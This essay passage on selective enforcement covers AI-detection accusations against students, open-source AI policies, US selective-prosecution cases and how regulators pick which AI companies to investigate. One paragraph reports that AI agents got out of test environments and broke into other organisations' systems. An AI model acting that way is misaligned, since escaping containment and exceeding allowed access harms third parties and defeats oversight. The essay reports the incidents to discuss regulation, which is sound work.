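Teachers' suspicions also affect who gets accused. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, 20 percent of Black teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, compared with 7 percent of white and 10 percent of Hispanic teenagers (Klein, 2024, *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI to Cheat*). Nobody checked whether the teenagers were innocent, and the survey can't show whether the gap comes from biased teachers or from schools that use worse software. Still, the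 whole gap could be an illusion only if white students were much more reluctant than Black students to report a false accusation.

An unbiased detector doesn't prevent selective enforcement if teachers choose whose work to check. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest essays from every group. A teacher who runs it on 30 percent of one group's essays and 10 percent of another's will falsely accuse three of every 1,000 honest students in the first group and one of every 1,000 in the second.

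Some projects openly enforce their AI rules on suspicion, without a detector. The Open Transit Software Foundation, which makes software for public transport, lets contributors use AI if they clean up the output and can explain every part of the code. But its maintainers may close any contribution that looks machine-made, and they won't debate whether it was. If they think it was, "that's enough", Brethorst writes in *Our Policy on AI-Generated Contributions*. They ban people who repeatedly submit AI-generated work.

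Rejecting a single contribution this way is defensible, because the contributor loses only an afternoon's work. A ban harms a contributor more, and two mistaken hunches are poor grounds for one. The maintainers are also likely to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt but not a stranger. Brethorst advises contributors to remove redundant comments and overlong variable names, so an AI user who knows what maintainers look for can pass, while someone who naturally writes that way can't. Maintainers could reduce the unfairness by asking contributors to explain their code before banning them, a test already in their policy.

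### Why courts seldom intervene

In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court ruled that selective enforcement can be unconstitutional. San Francisco required its supervisors' consent to run a laundry in a wooden building. The supervisors turned down about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. The Court freed two Chinese laundrymen who had gone to jail for working without consent, and held that officials violate the constitution if they apply a fair-looking law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

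Few later defendants have had such one-sided figures. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and had written to the government to say so. An estimated 674,000 men had failed to register, but the government prosecuted only men who reported themselves or whom others reported, and who still refused after a warning. Wayte argued that this punished protesters for speaking out. The Court disagreed, holding that a defendant must show that the policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, meaning that officials chose people *because of* their protest and not merely knowing that protesters would bear the burden. The government had ordinary reasons for its policy, since the letters provided names and proof of intent with little effort, and prosecuting men who defied the law publicly could deter others.

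*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made such purposes harder to uncover. Black defendants facing federal charges in Los Angeles for dealing crack cocaine asked to see the prosecutors' records. They pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar cases the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Court refused because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the government could have prosecuted for the same conduct but didn't, even though much of the evidence about such people is in the records they had asked to see.

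The Court was cautious because judges know less than prosecutors about the strength of cases and the best use of limited staff, and because opening the files in every case would delay trials. As a result, though, a defendant from the closely watched group in the earlier example could prove the three-to-one ratio and still lose, since prosecutors could lawfully explain it by saying that the cases against that group took fewer resources.

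Students accused of using AI would face the same difficulty. A public university such as Berkeley has to respect equal protection, but evidence that its detector flags more non-native speakers proves an unequal effect, not a discriminatory purpose. English law is more favourable to students. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts an ethnic or national group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever the university's motive, unless the university can justify it as proportionate. In either country, an innocent student's best argument is usually that the evidence is too weak.

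### Which AI companies regulators investigate

The government's policy in *Wayte* resembles how regulators have approached AI incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the year.

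Two inquiries are too few to establish a pattern, and Axios reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Regulators sometimes act without a confession, as when several investigated Grok because its images were public. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the small company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

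Regulators also have good reason to start with the largest developers, which have the most capable models and the most users. Each violation by these developers can do more harm, so preventing it justifies more spending. The EU's AI Act makes this priority explicit by placing extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, Gyges likewise wants regulation to fall first on companies that sell AI services, and thinks the public will accept rules on training models only if governments apply them even-handedly.

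A large company's size doesn't justify leniency when it hides incidents. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and that 10 percent of hidden incidents are discovered. Hiding the incident is then cheaper unless being caught costs more than $100 million. If regulators mainly pursue companies that disclose, they will learn about fewer incidents. A foreign developer that publishes nothing may escape enforcement entirely, like the pornography sites that ignored American age-check requirements.

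Aviation regulators have dealt with this by rewarding disclosure. American pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the violation stays on their record. AI regulators could likewise investigate disclosed incidents but reserve their heaviest fines for concealed ones. They could also test some companies that have reported nothing.

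### Priorities, mercy and audits

Defenders of weakly enforced rules can reply that every enforcer sets priorities. Thomas (2024), in the Washington University Law Review, rejects the idea that a state must always enforce all of its laws, and argues that too much enforcement is inefficient, oppressive and self-defeating. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) shows that prosecutors have long declined whole categories of cases, including vice and property offences, although they often claim to decide each case on its own facts. A prosecutor who announces such a category in advance treats everyone in it alike and gives people who disagree a chance to object, protections that an unannounced habit of letting some people off does not provide.

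The economist Bryan Caplan defends lax enforcement as a mercy. In Econlib's *Social Desirability Bias vs. Punishment*, he argues that politicians pass strict laws because they sound good, but enforce them loosely because strict enforcement would look monstrous. This leaves people "freer than the law admits". For example, a homeowner who adds a bathroom without a permit will probably never hear from the authorities. This leniency is a benefit, and perfect enforcement of a bad rule would be worse.

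But Caplan adds the condition that people must not call too much attention to themselves, which is easier for some than for others. A homeowner on bad terms with the neighbours can't be sure of keeping the bathroom secret. One reader, Aaron Stewart, replied to Caplan that when nearly everyone speeds, an officer has to choose whom to stop for some other reason, perhaps an expensive car, a bumper sticker or the colour of the driver's skin. The mercy also depends on the official's continued goodwill, which a person can lose overnight by annoying the official.

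Random checks remove the choice of whom to punish. If officials draw 100 of 10,000 violators by lot, each has a 1 percent chance of punishment, whichever group they belong to. An instructor with 100 students could draw ten names after each essay and question each of those students for ten minutes, which would take less than two hours. ICML also avoided this choice by hiding its instruction in every paper, so no organiser had to decide which reviewers looked suspicious. But random selection means spending time on people nobody suspects, and it doesn't correct a test that makes more mistakes about one group than another.

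Published criteria leave officials less room for favouritism, but a neutrally worded criterion can still affect groups unequally. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't record anyone's race. Much of the gap came from the agency's focus on people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, whose returns it could check cheaply by post. An institution that publishes its criteria therefore also needs to check which groups they affect most. For instance, a university could count accusations of AI use and acquittals by students' first language each year, and stop using a detector if accusations based on it are repeatedly dismissed for one group.

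### Equal enforcement, a narrower rule or repeal

Another of Caplan's readers proposed voiding any law that officials enforce inconsistently, such as a murder law they ignore when the victims are homeless. Voiding that law would hurt homeless people again by removing what protection they have. When the conduct does grave harm and officials can detect it, the better remedy is to enforce the rule for everyone, which in St. Louis would mean solving more killings of Black people.

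Few people who object to the racial gap in arrests for cannabis possession want to close it by raising everyone else's arrest rate to match that of Black people, and it would be a poor remedy. American police made almost 700,000 cannabis arrests in 2018. If they had arrested everyone at the rate they arrested Black people, the total would have been roughly 1.9 million.

Justice Robert Jackson argued in a 1949 Supreme Court opinion that the best protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone whatever they impose on a minority, because a majority subject to a bad law will vote against it. A rule-maker can apply this idea by asking whether it would keep a rule if it had to punish every violator it could identify. It would plainly keep a rule against murder or against inventing citations in court filings.

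If an institution would punish only some violations of a rule, the rule should cover only those. A law school that would never punish a student for having a chatbot fix commas could drop the grammar clause and keep the ban on generated paragraphs. Violations of the narrower ban would be harder to prove, because detectors confuse corrected text with generated text. The school could partly make up for that by asking for drafts before it accuses anyone.

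If the rule-maker would not want to punish even the clearest violations, it should repeal the penalty. *Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) notes that some American states still make it a crime to swear or to spit on the street. Police rarely enforce such laws, but an officer who wants to arrest somebody can use them as a lawful excuse. An institution that values the rule's message can keep it without the penalty, much as Gentoo asks contributors not to send AI-made work but doesn't look for those who do.
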